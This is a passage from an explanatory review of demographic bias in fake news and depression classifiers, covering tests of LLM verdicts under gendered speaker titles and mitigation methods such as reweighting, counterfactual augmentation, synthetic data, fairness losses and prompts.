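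A classifier trained on both the statement and the speaker's title could learn that councilwomen's statements are labeled false more often than councilmen's. If it relied on the percentage labeled false for each title, it would rate a statement 63% likely to be false from a councilwoman when it rated the same statement 50% likely to be false from a councilman. The classifier would learn this pattern even if it existed only because of which statements PolitiFact's journalists chose to check.

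### Classifiers trained on the skewed data

Sobhani and Delany (2024), cited by Chalehchaleh and colleagues, found more male-associated than female-associated texts in fake news datasets, and BERT-based classifiers trained on those datasets performed better on the male-associated texts. In *Does Gender Matter?*, Sallami and Aïmeur (2024) studied the same problem and proposed ways to reduce it. They found that gender bias affects model performance, according to a later review by Aïmeur and colleagues. Aïmeur and colleagues also write that research on bias in fake news detection has concentrated on politics.

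A lower score on texts about women does not by itself show that a classifier reacts to gender, since those texts may also differ in topic.

The shortage of texts about women also makes a gap in classifier performance between the genders harder to measure. With 375 fake items about men and 125 about women, for example, the margin of error for a gap in recall is about 9 points, so a real gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

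### The same statement from a man and a woman

*Unequal Verdicts*, by Chalehchaleh and colleagues, directly tested how fake news detection responds to a speaker's gender. The researchers used a language model to suggest neutral, male and female versions of each speaker's job title, such as "Congress Member", "Congressman" and "Congresswoman", and people checked every one. The researchers then removed speakers that were groups or not people, as well as statements or titles that revealed the speaker's identity or gender. This left 8,243 statements, 3,438 of them false.

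The researchers tested every statement with each of the three titles on six language models. Five were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, run in a compressed 4-bit form, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers told each model that it was a fake news detection expert and asked for a one-word answer, TRUE or FALSE. They repeated the whole test five times.

One false statement in the data claims that illegal immigration costs a state's taxpayers over $3 billion a year. GPT-4.1 Mini labeled it false when the speaker's title was "Assembly Member" or "Assemblywoman", but true when it was "Assemblyman". A fact-checking system that relied on these labels would let the false claim through only when the speaker had the male title.

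Each of these verdicts was the majority of five answers, but even a majority can change by chance. If the model calls the statement false 60% of the time, whatever the title, the majority of five answers will be "false" only 68% of the time. There is then a 65% chance that the three titles will not all get the same verdict. An example picked from thousands of statements is therefore weak evidence about the effect of gender.

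Another problem is that in two of the four published examples, the speaker talks about himself or herself, in one case claiming to have been censored for a year. Whether that is true depends on who is speaking, so a model could reasonably answer differently for a different person. One of the titles is "Former Female President", although the United States has never had a female president.

### How often the verdicts changed

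The share of statements whose verdict changed across the three titles ranged from 9.79% for Qwen-3 14B to 35.13% for Llama-3.2 3B. Between the male and female titles alone, it ranged from 6.5% to 23.6%. In five of the six models, verdicts changed more often on true statements than on false ones, by 1.6 to 8 percentage points. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that gender has more influence when a claim contains no obvious sign of falsehood, but the models may simply have been less sure about the true statements.

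The study has no baseline for how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated, so these figures cannot show how many of the changes were due to gender. Chance alone would produce Llama-3.2 3B's male-female flip rate of 23.6% if the model gave its less common answer to each statement 14% of the time. The researchers had run every prompt five times, so comparing one run with another for the same title would have given the baseline without new requests to the models.

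The published figures still allow a rough test. If the titles made no difference, the flip rate should be about the same for all three pairs of titles. For Llama-3.2 3B, the three rates lie between 23.1% and 23.6%, and for Phi-4 14B between 14.2% and 14.6%, so most of their flips could be noise. (Equal rates do not prove it, because each title could also affect different statements.)

For GPT-4.1 Mini, by contrast, the published disagreement rates imply that 6.5% of verdicts changed between male and female titles, 10.4% between neutral and male ones, and 10.9% between neutral and female ones. Adding a gender must therefore have affected its answers in some way. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suspect that explicit gender terms trigger the model's safety training and make it more consistent. A simpler possibility is that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" are more similar to each other than either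 is to "Judge".

Even GPT-4.1 Mini's 6.5% may be mostly noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested how consistently language models evaluate answers and found that GPT-4.1 Mini's flip rate on identical prompts was 13.9% at a temperature of 1 and 7.9% at a temperature of zero. These numbers cannot serve as the missing baseline because the study used only 29 questions and a different task. Bellibatlu and colleagues explain that some noise remains at a temperature of zero because a model's calculations on a company's servers can vary slightly with the other requests being processed at the same time.

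Using the same random seed for both versions of a prompt, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* did, can remove much of the noise. In the earlier example, where a model calls a statement false 30% of the time for a man and 40% for a woman, separately sampled verdicts differ 46% of the time. If the same random number decides both one-word answers, the verdicts differ only when that number falls between 0.3 and 0.4, which happens 10% of the time.

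### Which gender the models favoured

The missing baseline matters much less when testing whether a model favours one gender, because random noise shifts verdicts equally in both directions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model answered "false" for one title than for another. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Model | Male compared with neutral | Female compared with neutral | Male compared with female |
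|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | +3.3 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +2.6 | – | +2.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | – | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | −1.0 | – | −0.8 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −1.0 | – | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | – | – | – |

Three models labelled statements false more often when the speaker was a man, and two did so slightly more often when the speaker was a woman. Changing the speaker from a man to a woman flipped 23.6% of Llama-3.2 3B's verdicts. For every 1,000 statements, about 129 verdicts changed from false to true and 107 from true to false, so most of the changes cancelled out, leaving a difference of 2.2 percentage points.

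The effects are small even where they are statistically significant. Chalehchaleh and colleagues report them as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation, for which 0.2 usually counts as small. The largest was 0.17, for Gemma's male titles compared with neutral ones, and the largest between male and female titles was 0.11. Differences this small can reach significance because the test covered more than 8,000 statements. The equalized odds gap between men and women was at most 2.81 points, so a model would wrongly flag at most 28 more of every 1,000 true statements for one gender than the other.

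Gender may not have caused even these differences. A model that associated politicians mainly with men would give similar verdicts for "Judge" and "Male Judge" and different ones mainly for "Female Judge". Of the five models with a significant difference, only Llama-3.2 3B fits that pattern. In the other four, the male title shifted the verdicts more than the female one, possibly because people rarely write "male judge". Comparing ordinary pairs such as "Congressman" and "Congresswoman" separately from pairs made by adding "Male" and "Female" would test this, as would using first names.

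People show a similar tendency to doubt men more. In an online experiment that imitated a Twitter feed, Shurchkov, an economist at Wellesley College, found that users flagged posts by women less often than identical posts by men. Male users became more likely to flag women's posts as the topic became more stereotypically male. Language models could have learned this tendency from human writing, but that would not explain why Phi-4 and Qwen-3 showed the opposite one. The experiment also suggests checking the models by topic, because a small average difference could hide larger ones that cancel out.

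### Newer models

The models in *Unequal Verdicts* are small or date from 2025, so its results may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026. The closest test of newer models changed the speaker's job instead of gender. Such cues can matter more than demographic ones. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, which tested 11 models on decisions such as hiring and investment, authority cues changed 5.8% of verdicts on average, compared with 2.2% for demographic cues.

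In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) attached an invented social media profile to each PolitiFact claim, then changed only the person's job, for example from a line cook to an accountant. Their design avoided several weaknesses of the gender experiment. They left out first-person claims and kept only claims that PolitiFact had rated clearly true or clearly false. They also changed the person's star sign, which cannot affect the truth of a claim, to see how much the models reacted to irrelevant details.

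Seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were tested on 800 claims in October 2026. None was more likely to judge a claim false when the person making it had a lower-status job. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a reliable difference, rating claims from people with lower-status jobs 0.62 points less likely to be false on a scale from 0 to 100.

The models did take the profile into account, since all of them rated the new claim as more likely to be false when the profile included the information that two of the person's earlier posts had been rated false. For Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, this effect appeared in the 0 to 100 ratings, but their one-word verdicts hardly changed. A gender test that recorded only true or false could miss a similar effect.

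The researchers also gave the Claude models the same one-word prompts twice, and 3% to 4% of the verdicts changed. A male-female flip rate of 4% in one of these models would therefore be no evidence of gender bias. The gender experiment had no such same-prompt baseline.

For one open model, OLMo-2 32B, AlDahoul and Zaki avoided sampling by calculating the probability of each answer and taking the likelier one. About 2% of verdicts differed between a lower-status and a higher-status job, far below the 6.5% to 23.6% in the gender experiment. This fits the idea that many of the flips in the gender experiment were noise. But the gap could also arise because OLMo-2 is larger than any of the open models in that experiment, or because the cue was a job rather than a gender.

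Their work with open models suggests that further training may be one reason the direction of a bias can differ between models. They compared two models built on the same version of Llama 3.1 70B, one trained further by Meta and the other with an openly published method called Tülu-3. The Tülu-3 version became slightly more likely, by less than one percentage point, to judge a claim false when the speaker had a lower-status job, while Meta's version did not. If gender works in the same way, a result for one model is weak evidence about another, even when both were built on the same base.

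The commercial models made much larger errors unrelated to the speaker. When AlDahoul and Zaki removed the profiles, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini labeled 68% to 70% of the true claims as false. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79.

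## Mitigation by changing the training data

Developers can try to narrow a classifier's performance gap between groups by changing its training data. They can weight some texts more heavily, alter or translate texts, generate new ones with a language model, or collect new ones from people. Every method except collecting new texts reuses what a dataset or language model already contains. These methods can break a misleading link between a group and a label, but they add little information about how people missing from the data write. Few of the experiments below trained a depression or fake news classifier on the changed data and reported its errors for each group.

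### Reweighting

If depression is more common among the women in a dataset than among the men, a classifier can use signs of being a woman to guess the label. Reweighting weakens this link by making some examples count more than others during training. The usual weight for an example from group g with label y, which Kamiran and Calders proposed, is:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share.

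*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) used a training set of 142 DAIC-WOZ interviews, in which 24 of the 63 women and 19 of the 79 men had depression. The weight for a depressed woman is (63/142 × 43/142) / (24/142) = 0.79.

| | People | Expected if gender and depression were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed women | 24 | 19.1 | 0.79 |
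| Women without depression | 39 | 43.9 | 1.13 |
| Depressed men | 19 | 23.9 | 1.26 |
| Men without depression | 60 | 55.1 | 0.92 |

With these weights, depressed people carry 30% of the total weight among the women and 30% among the men, so gender no longer helps to predict the label. But the women's weights still add up to 63 and the men's to 79. A group that makes up 2% of a dataset keeps 2% of the total weight, so this formula does not correct representation skew.

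Reweighting needs a group label for every training example and, according to the standardised description in *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a model that can use the weights. It does not change the class labels, so a depressed person whom the dataset wrongly lists as healthy is still labelled healthy.

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), which weights training examples for text classification, assumes that a skewed dataset is a biased selection from an ideal population in which group and label are unrelated. This assumption is reasonable for fake news, since there is little reason to think that women's claims are false more often than men's. It fits depression badly, because surveys find the condition nearly twice as common in women.

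Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, worked out who is harmed when the assumption is wrong. For a logistic regression that uses gender as a feature, reweighting shifts the predicted log-odds of depression (the logarithm of the probability of depression divided by the probability of no depression) by the same amount for everyone in a group. The shift is the overall log-odds minus the group's log-odds. In the interview data, it is −0.35 for women and +0.32 for men. A woman with a predicted probability of 55% would drop to 46%, and a man at 45% would rise to 53%. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier would stop flagging her and start flagging him.

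Reweighting shifts the smaller group more because the larger group dominates the overall rate. Ionescu and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations with 10,000 people each. In one version, the minority made up 20% of people and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's true cases that the classifier missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from the classifier missing more minority cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have considered the reweighting a success.

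When the minority had the lower base rate, reweighting cut its missed cases by 11 points and raised the majority's by 2. The simulated labels were all correct. If a real dataset records too few of a group's true cases, for instance because its members seldom disclose a diagnosis, the group's recorded base rate is too low, and raising its scores may correct an error.

The simulations contained no text, and real depression datasets are usually too small to check the result. The DAIC-WOZ test set has seven depressed women and seven depressed men, so classifying one of them differently changes recall for that sex by 14 points, more than twice the harm that Ionescu and colleagues measured.

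### Equal counts

To correct representation skew, a developer has to change how much each group counts in training. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) describes two ways to give every combination of group and label the same influence. Down-sampling cuts each combination to the size of the smallest, and reweighting weights each example in inverse proportion to how common its combination is.

The smallest combination in the interview data is the 19 depressed men. Down-sampling would keep 19 people from each of the four combinations, 76 in all, and discard 66 of the 142. The share of data lost grows quickly as a group gets smaller. Suppose a dataset has 960 members of group A, half of them depressed, and 40 members of group B, 10 of them depressed. Down-sampling leaves 10 people in each combination and discards 96% of the data, including 20 of the 40 members of group B.

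Weighting keeps everyone in the data, but each depressed member of B counts as much as 48 depressed members of A. Copying the 10 people until there are 480 of them has much the same effect. With either method, the classifier still has only 10 people to learn from about how depressed members of B write, and it may memorise them. If software inferred the group labels and wrongly placed one of those people in B, a tenth of the evidence about depression in B comes from someone outside the group. When Aguirre and colleagues balanced their Twitter data equally, the gap between white men and men of colour narrowed mostly because results for white men got worse.

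### Swapping group terms

Counterfactual augmentation adds altered copies of the texts a dataset already has. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) used it for programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to, because over 80% of the people with gendered pronouns in the training text were male. The basic procedure is:

1. Make a list of paired terms, such as "he" and "she" or "councilman" and "councilwoman".
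2. Find these terms in each training text and replace each with its partner.
3. Give the altered copy the same label as the original.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

Suppose a dataset has 500 statements by men, 219 of them false, and 100 by women, 57 of them false, roughly the rates in the LIAR statements that Chalehchaleh and colleagues used. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each statement gives 600 statements by men and 600 by women, with 276 false in each group, so the speaker's title no longer predicts the label. But 500 of the statements now attributed to women are men's statements with a word or two changed, and they still cover the topics that men talked about.

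Names cause much of the difficulty in swapping gender in a text. Changing "he" to "she" but leaving "John" makes the text inconsistent, so the names have to change too. *It's All in the Name* (2019) paired the 2,500 most common American first names of each gender, matching them by how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender. Without matching by frequency, the common "James" could become the rare "Sybil" throughout the data. Many names, such as "Grace" and "Will", are also ordinary words, and a simple program would swap them even where they aren't names.

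Names are even less reliable as signs of race, because people of various backgrounds share most of them, as *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) points out. The workers who rewrote texts for the paper had to judge for themselves which names suggested a particular group.

Swapping names between countries is technically easy. To test classifiers, *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) used software to find people's names in tweets and replaced them with common names of the same gender from another country. A developer could build training data in the same way. In news, however, this destroys much of the content. *Dynaboard* (2021) warns that swapping the name of a well-known entity can change what matters for the label. For example, if a common Indian name replaces "Trump" in an article about an American election, the article no longer refers to the real candidate.

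Some claims are true of only one person. "Angela Merkel was the first woman to serve as German chancellor" is true, but "Gerhard Schröder was the first man to serve as German chancellor" is false. The procedure would label both as true, so the classifier would be trained on a wrong label. LIAR contains many statements by politicians about their own records, which can be mislabeled in the same way. A developer can leave such statements out, but this makes the dataset smaller.

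Swapped group terms also need to fit the grammar and the local context. For Dutch hate speech, Bauer and colleagues wrote their own list of 85 group terms instead of translating an English one, because Moroccans are a common target in the Netherlands and Sikhs are not. They found 2,649 posts that contained a listed term and used four methods to make copies with the term changed. A dictionary that swapped terms only within the same category and part of speech produced 20,393 copies and the fewest grammatical errors, though it still turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". Another method kept any swap that a language model scored as at least as likely as the original sentence. The other two used a large language model to rewrite the posts.

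Swapping changed detection very little, although the best version greatly reduced the equalized odds gap. On a plain average over the four categories of post, all five classifiers have F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.63. The paper's overall F1 scores vary more, with 0.75 for the original classifier, 0.79 for the dictionary and likelihood versions, and 0.61 for both versions with model-written copies. But the two low figures match the plain average, while the others appear to give common categories more weight.

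Less evidence is available for fake news. *Tracing Bias for Fairer Content-Based Misinformation Detection* altered misinformation datasets using words that signal demographic groups, and found that language models fine-tuned on the altered data had better fairness scores. Sallami and Aïmeur had worked on gender alone the year before. Better fairness scores are useful only if the classifier can still tell false stories from true ones.

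### Removing cues

*A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, the study of anxiety in children's clinical records, found that its classifier missed a larger share of girls with anxiety than of boys, by 9 percentage points on average. The researchers tried removing cues rather than swapping them, because swapping could produce unrealistic combinations of symptoms. They changed the training notes in two ways, each time retraining the classifier and testing it on the original notes.

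One change replaced names with "person1", "person2" and so on, and "he" and "she" with "they". The gap then grew by about a point, probably because gender words were not the main difference between the notes. Boys' notes were about 500 words longer on average and came more often from specialist departments such as neurology, while girls' notes came mostly from general and developmental paediatrics.

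In the other change, the researchers dropped the 20% of sentences with the fewest distinctive words, and they report that this cut the average gap by 27%. The table gives the percentage of children with anxiety whom the classifier missed.

| Age | Boys, original | Girls, original | Boys, sentences dropped | Girls, sentences dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 37 | 34 | 36 |
| 8 | 58 | 62 | 42 | 42 |
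| 10 | 28 | 36 | 27 | 41 |
| 12 | 28 | 36 | 39 | 48 |
| 15 | 42 | 55 | 36 | 43 |

At age 5 the gap nearly closed, but almost entirely because the classifier missed more boys. At ages 10 and 12 it widened. Fifteen-year-old girls benefited, but false alarms rose from 24% to 35% for girls and from 26% to 44% for boys. The classifier was weak overall, with about 61% accuracy on groups in which half the children had anxiety.

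In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much misinformation classifiers depend on stylistic cues. They used a language model to tie a style to the label in the training texts, then changed that link in the test. When the style was a positive or negative tone, BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78% to 9%, far below chance, so it must have learned the tone instead of the content. To weaken these cues, they added paraphrases, factual summaries and emotionally neutral versions of the training texts, and they report that this made five kinds of classifier consistently more robust. The method needs no group labels, so it is practical for fake news datasets that have no information about people. It could also help groups whose style happens to resemble that of fake news, although the experiments did not measure this.

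### Translation and multilingual training

A developer with no Swahili dataset can translate an English one for training, or train on the English data and translate Swahili posts into English before classifying them. Translation doesn't change whether a claim is true, so the labels remain valid, but it doesn't change the subject matter either. A Swahili version of LIAR still consists of statements about American politics, so a classifier trained on it may learn Swahili words but nothing about Kenyan rumours or institutions.

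Wang and colleagues report that automatic translation often loses nuances of meaning and sentence structure, which lowers the quality of the dataset and of the classifiers trained on it. Translation also misses cultural differences in how people express depression. The Filipino user's wish for a very long vacation sounds cheerful in English, and even a good translation of an English dataset contains few of the bodily complaints that patients in some countries report.

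Multilingual training requires no translation. The developer starts with a model that has already learned from text in many languages, fine-tunes it on labelled data in some of them, and applies it to the rest. This works partly because such models represent similar sentences similarly across languages. In the BLUFF experiments by Lucas and colleagues, joint training raised average scores for both low-resource and high-resource languages and narrowed the gap between them. Scores were still far lower on datasets from other sources.

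Pre-training on the target language does not always beat the multilingual approach. Wang and colleagues cite work on Bangla fake news in which BERT outperformed BanglaBERT, a model made for Bangla, and work on Malay in which MalayBERT did best.

Even a modest amount of local labelled data can make a large difference, as it did for the small model Ministral in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*. Wang and colleagues list fake news datasets that could serve the same purpose in languages such as Amharic, Kurdish, Tamil and Urdu. The datasets range from 220 items in Danish to nearly 50,000 in Bangla.

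### Synthetic text for missing groups

A large language model can write posts in the voice of any group in seconds. *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such posts resemble what people write. The researchers asked GPT-3 to act as a depressed person of a given race and gender and describe the main source of stress in their life. The resulting 3,120 posts were split equally among four racial groups. The researchers compared the topics of these posts with those of 2,607 answers that real people had given to a similar question.

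Eight of the eleven broad topics in the synthetic posts, including work, money and family, also appeared in the human answers, but the match is looser than this count suggests. On a similarity measure where two random sets of words score 0.75, the synthetic and human versions of the family topic scored 0.78, although most of the other topics scored 0.84 or more.

Racism and police violence was a topic only in the synthetic posts, as was immigration status. GPT-3 wrote about racism most often for African American personas and about immigration most often for Hispanic ones. Both are real sources of stress, and they may have been too rare to register as topics in the human sample, which had only 221 Black and 277 Latino respondents. Still, a classifier trained on the synthetic posts could learn to associate depression in Black people with posts about police violence, and miss a depressed Black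 person who writes about a divorce.

Newer models can err in the opposite direction. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compared posts that three language models wrote in the voice of disabled people with posts by disabled Reddit users. Of the real posts, 53% were negative in tone, 20% showed signs of severe depression and 26% of moderate depression. The models favoured words such as "grateful", "proud" and "joy". If a developer used such posts to represent this group in a depression dataset, the classifier would learn that disabled people are seldom unhappy.

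Mankarious and Zirikly (2026), in *Style Transfer as Bias Mitigation*, tried to fill a specific gap. Their Arabic social media dataset has 127 men with depression and only 44 women. They had GPT-4o rewrite 2,265 posts by men as if women had written them, in five ways, and trained a separate model to imitate each kind of rewriting:

- change only the grammatical gender;
- use stronger adjectives;
- make the writing more personal;
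- make it more polite and hesitant;
- make it more emotional.

In the last version, "I felt pressure" becomes "I felt great pressure and clear tension".

Mankarious and Zirikly acknowledge that these categories may look like stereotypes and do not hold for all women, and say they adopted them to simplify the task. If the added women all describe distress in emotional terms, a classifier will be less likely to detect depression in a woman who writes flatly. Even the simplest rewriting, which swapped grammatical gender, shortened the posts from an average of 34 words to 26, though it should have left their length unchanged. The researchers measured how well the output kept the original meaning but did not train a depression classifier on it, so it is not known whether the added posts would help women.

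Models may also fail to write in a recognisable demographic voice. Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite news items as a young or old, male or female author would, but three expert judges could barely tell which kind of author was intended. Their agreement with the intended author was 0.035, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for explicit changes such as a formal or informal tone. Adding such demographic rewrites would make a dataset look balanced without adding any information about the groups.

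Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, tested the cheapest way to add languages to a dataset. They took English descriptions of 12 invented patients with depression of varying severity, which earlier researchers had validated, and changed only the nationality and the language. A language model then interviewed each patient in English, Mandarin, Hindi or Bengali. Five models read the interviews in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, excluding ties. Guessing would score 50%.

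| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 85 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98 | 85 | 67 | 63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89 | 80 | 73 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 76 | 65 | 45 |

Every judge did best in English. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language may not be enough, because it can make the severity inconsistent across languages. But the lower Bengali scores seem to come more from the judges than from the interviews. The two larger models were right at least 91% of the time on the same Bengali interviews that Llama judged poorly, so those interviews must have contained signs of severity. Of the 66 pairs in each language, GPT-4o-mini got two fewer right in Bengali than in English.

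The symptoms came from English profiles, so the test measures only whether a Bengali text conveys an English description of depression. Even if every score were 95, people in Bangladesh might describe depression differently.

Some researchers limit what they ask models to imitate. *VERA-MH* (2026), which uses 100 simulated users to test mental health chatbots, gives them an age and a gender but no race, and keeps their names out of the prompt, to avoid stereotyped behaviour. This removes one source of error but makes it impossible to measure a racial gap. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (2025), by contrast, filled gaps in a set of Reddit posts used to test for bias. It added 176 artificial posts for race but only four for gender, and warns that the categories with more artificial posts may skew its results.

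### Collecting new data

Only new texts from real people can show how a group missing from a dataset writes. One way to collect them is cohort sampling, which Amir and colleagues used in 2019 with American Twitter users. Researchers first choose a sample that matches the population on traits such as age, gender and race, then look for signs of illness in it, so the data can include people who never announce a diagnosis. On Twitter, however, researchers have to infer these traits, and the sample can only represent people who use the platform.

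Recruiting people who state their own traits and fill in a questionnaire solves the labelling problem but costs far more. Measuring a recall gap with a margin of error of 6 points takes about 400 depressed people in each group. If 10% of women and 5% of men are depressed, researchers would have to recruit 4,000 women and 8,000 men. The same precision within each of four racial groups would take 48,000 people.

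Recruitment doesn't produce balance by itself either. In the survey that Mori and colleagues used for comparison, 1,761 of the 2,607 respondents identified themselves as white. Researchers who want equal precision for each group have to set quotas and keep recruiting from the smaller groups after the larger groups' quotas are full.

Puspo and colleagues say few mental health datasets come from outside social media, partly because of the work involved, including ethics reviews, annotator training and repeated requests for permission.

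Recording race alongside a diagnosis also puts participants' privacy at risk. If a dataset lists age band, gender, race and depression score, and only one participant is a Black woman over 65, anyone who knows she took part can find her score without her name. The risk is greatest for people from the smallest groups, whose data researchers most need. Developers can reduce it by using broad age bands, storing the demographic details separately, or requiring users to sign an agreement. Puspo and colleagues found that datasets with signed agreements generally had more citations per year than public ones, so controlled access need not stop researchers from using the data.

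Fake news datasets need local people earlier, to help decide which claims to check. Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, warns its colleagues against checking only false claims by women while checking men's claims that might be true or false. A dataset built this way would make women look less truthful, and reweighting could not recover the true claims that nobody checked. Local fact-checkers know which rumours matter and what a place name or party slogan implies, but their verdicts can be biased too. Aïmeur and colleagues note that the organisations that supply labels may be biased and may not explain their methods, and that some credibility raters are businesses.

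Documentation lets others check for such problems. Wang and colleagues found that fake news datasets often don't make clear how people labelled the texts. Useful documentation would include where the texts came from, who chose and labelled them, which languages those people speak, how often they disagreed, and how many true and false items the dataset has for each region and group. This information is easy to collect during the work but often impossible to reconstruct later.

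## Mitigation by changing the training objective, threshold or prompt

Developers can also change how a classifier learns or makes decisions without changing the data. They can give errors on a poorly served group more weight during training, remove signs of group membership from the model, set a separate threshold for each group, or instruct a language model to be fair. In the most detailed test on depression interviews, such changes narrowed the gaps in recall largely because the classifier flagged many more people, including people without depression.

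### Loss functions for the worst-served group

Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss for that example is −ln p, which is 0.11 at 90% and 1.61 at 20%. Training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result.

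Junias and colleagues tried two replacements when they fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The worst-group loss counts only the group with the highest average loss:

L = max over groups s of CE(s)

The fairness-regularized loss keeps the ordinary average and adds a penalty for the largest difference between any two groups:

L = L(base) + λ × max over pairs i, j of |L(i) − L(j)|

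Suppose group A makes up 80% of the data and has an average loss of 0.4, while group B makes up the other 20% and has an average loss of 0.9. The ordinary loss is 0.5. The worst-group loss is 0.9, so training uses only B's loss until it falls below A's. With λ = 0.3, the regularized loss is 0.5 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.65.

The regularized loss can also fall when a model gets worse. If B, with 20% of the data, were the better-served group, raising its loss by 0.1 would add 0.02 to the average and subtract 0.03 from the penalty. Such a change lowers the total whenever λ is larger than the better-served group's share of the data.

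The table shows the results by race. The data included only nine African American, three Hispanic and 21 white participants with depression.

| Loss | Group | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | African American | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary | Hispanic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | White | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Worst-group | African American | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
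| Worst-group | Hispanic | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Worst-group | White | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Regularized | African American | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Regularized | Hispanic | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Regularized | White | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Under the worst-group loss, recall for Hispanic participants rose from 0 to 0.88. Three of them were depressed, so the classifier correctly flagged fewer than three people on average, and its precision of 0.24 implies about eight wrong flags. White participants did worse and became the group with the lowest balanced accuracy. Even so, the lowest balanced accuracy of any group rose from 0.50 to 0.65.

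Under the worst-group loss, the gap in recall between white and Hispanic participants went from 71 points in favour of white participants to 25 points in favour of Hispanic participants. The study's fairness score, which is one minus the size of this gap, rose from 0.29 to 0.75 but does not reflect the change in direction.

The regularized loss produced nearly perfect scores, 0.98 for Hispanic and 1.00 for African American participants compared with white ones, because the model flagged almost everyone. A recall of 0.98 to 1.00 with a balanced accuracy of about 0.57 implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 85% of the people without depression in every group. The researchers' method for choosing λ probably contributed. They tried values from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the one with the smallest recall gap on held-out interviews, but a model can close that gap by flagging everyone.

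For gender, the worst-group loss looks more successful at first.

| Loss | Recall, men | Recall, women | Balanced accuracy, men | Balanced accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Worst-group | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Regularized | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Recall rose sharply for both sexes, and the gap in recall between them shrank from 14 to 8 points. But balanced accuracy barely changed, because the false positive rate rose almost as much as recall. The published scores imply that it went from about 5% to 32% for men and from 8% to 35% for women. Lowering the threshold of the original model might have had a similar effect without retraining.

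The loss may not have caused the change. For the gender experiments with the new losses, the researchers cut the data to 19 people in each combination of gender and depression, and repeated this ten times. A classifier trained on data in which half the people are depressed will flag more people, whatever the loss. The reported precision of 0.69 for men also depends on that even split. Among the original 101 men, 19 of them depressed, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.35. The paper doesn't report training with the ordinary loss on the same reduced data, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the resampling.

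### Fairness instructions in prompts

Junias and colleagues also tested two longer versions of their plain prompt for GPT-4o-mini. The guided version added a list of signs to look for, such as first-person pronouns and negative emotion words. The other kept this list and added an instruction to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally whatever their gender, race or other protected characteristics.

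The table compares the plain prompt with the one that included fairness instructions, each with one, three or five labelled interviews as examples. The false positive rates are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy, so rounding may shift them by a percentage point or two.

| Examples | Prompt | Recall, men | Recall, women | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women |
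|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 74% | 81% | 36% | 23% |
| 1 | Fairness | 78% | 81% | 38% | 27% |
| 3 | Plain | 73% | 71% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | Fairness | 76% | 76% | 38% | 22% |
| 5 | Plain | 77% | 79% | 39% | 25% |
| 5 | Fairness | 88% | 87% | 58% | 49% |

With one example in the prompt, the fairness instructions narrowed the recall gap from 7 points to 3. The researchers write that the gap was statistically significant only without the instructions, but their table gives p-values of 0.070 without them and 0.088 with them, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. With three or five examples, the gap was only 2 points without the instructions, so there was little left to correct.

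The larger gap was in false positives. With three examples and the fairness instructions, recall was 76% for both sexes and the study's fairness score was a perfect 1.00. But among people without depression, the model wrongly flagged about 38% of men and 22% of women. A score that included false positives, such as equalized odds, would have shown a gap of 16 points.

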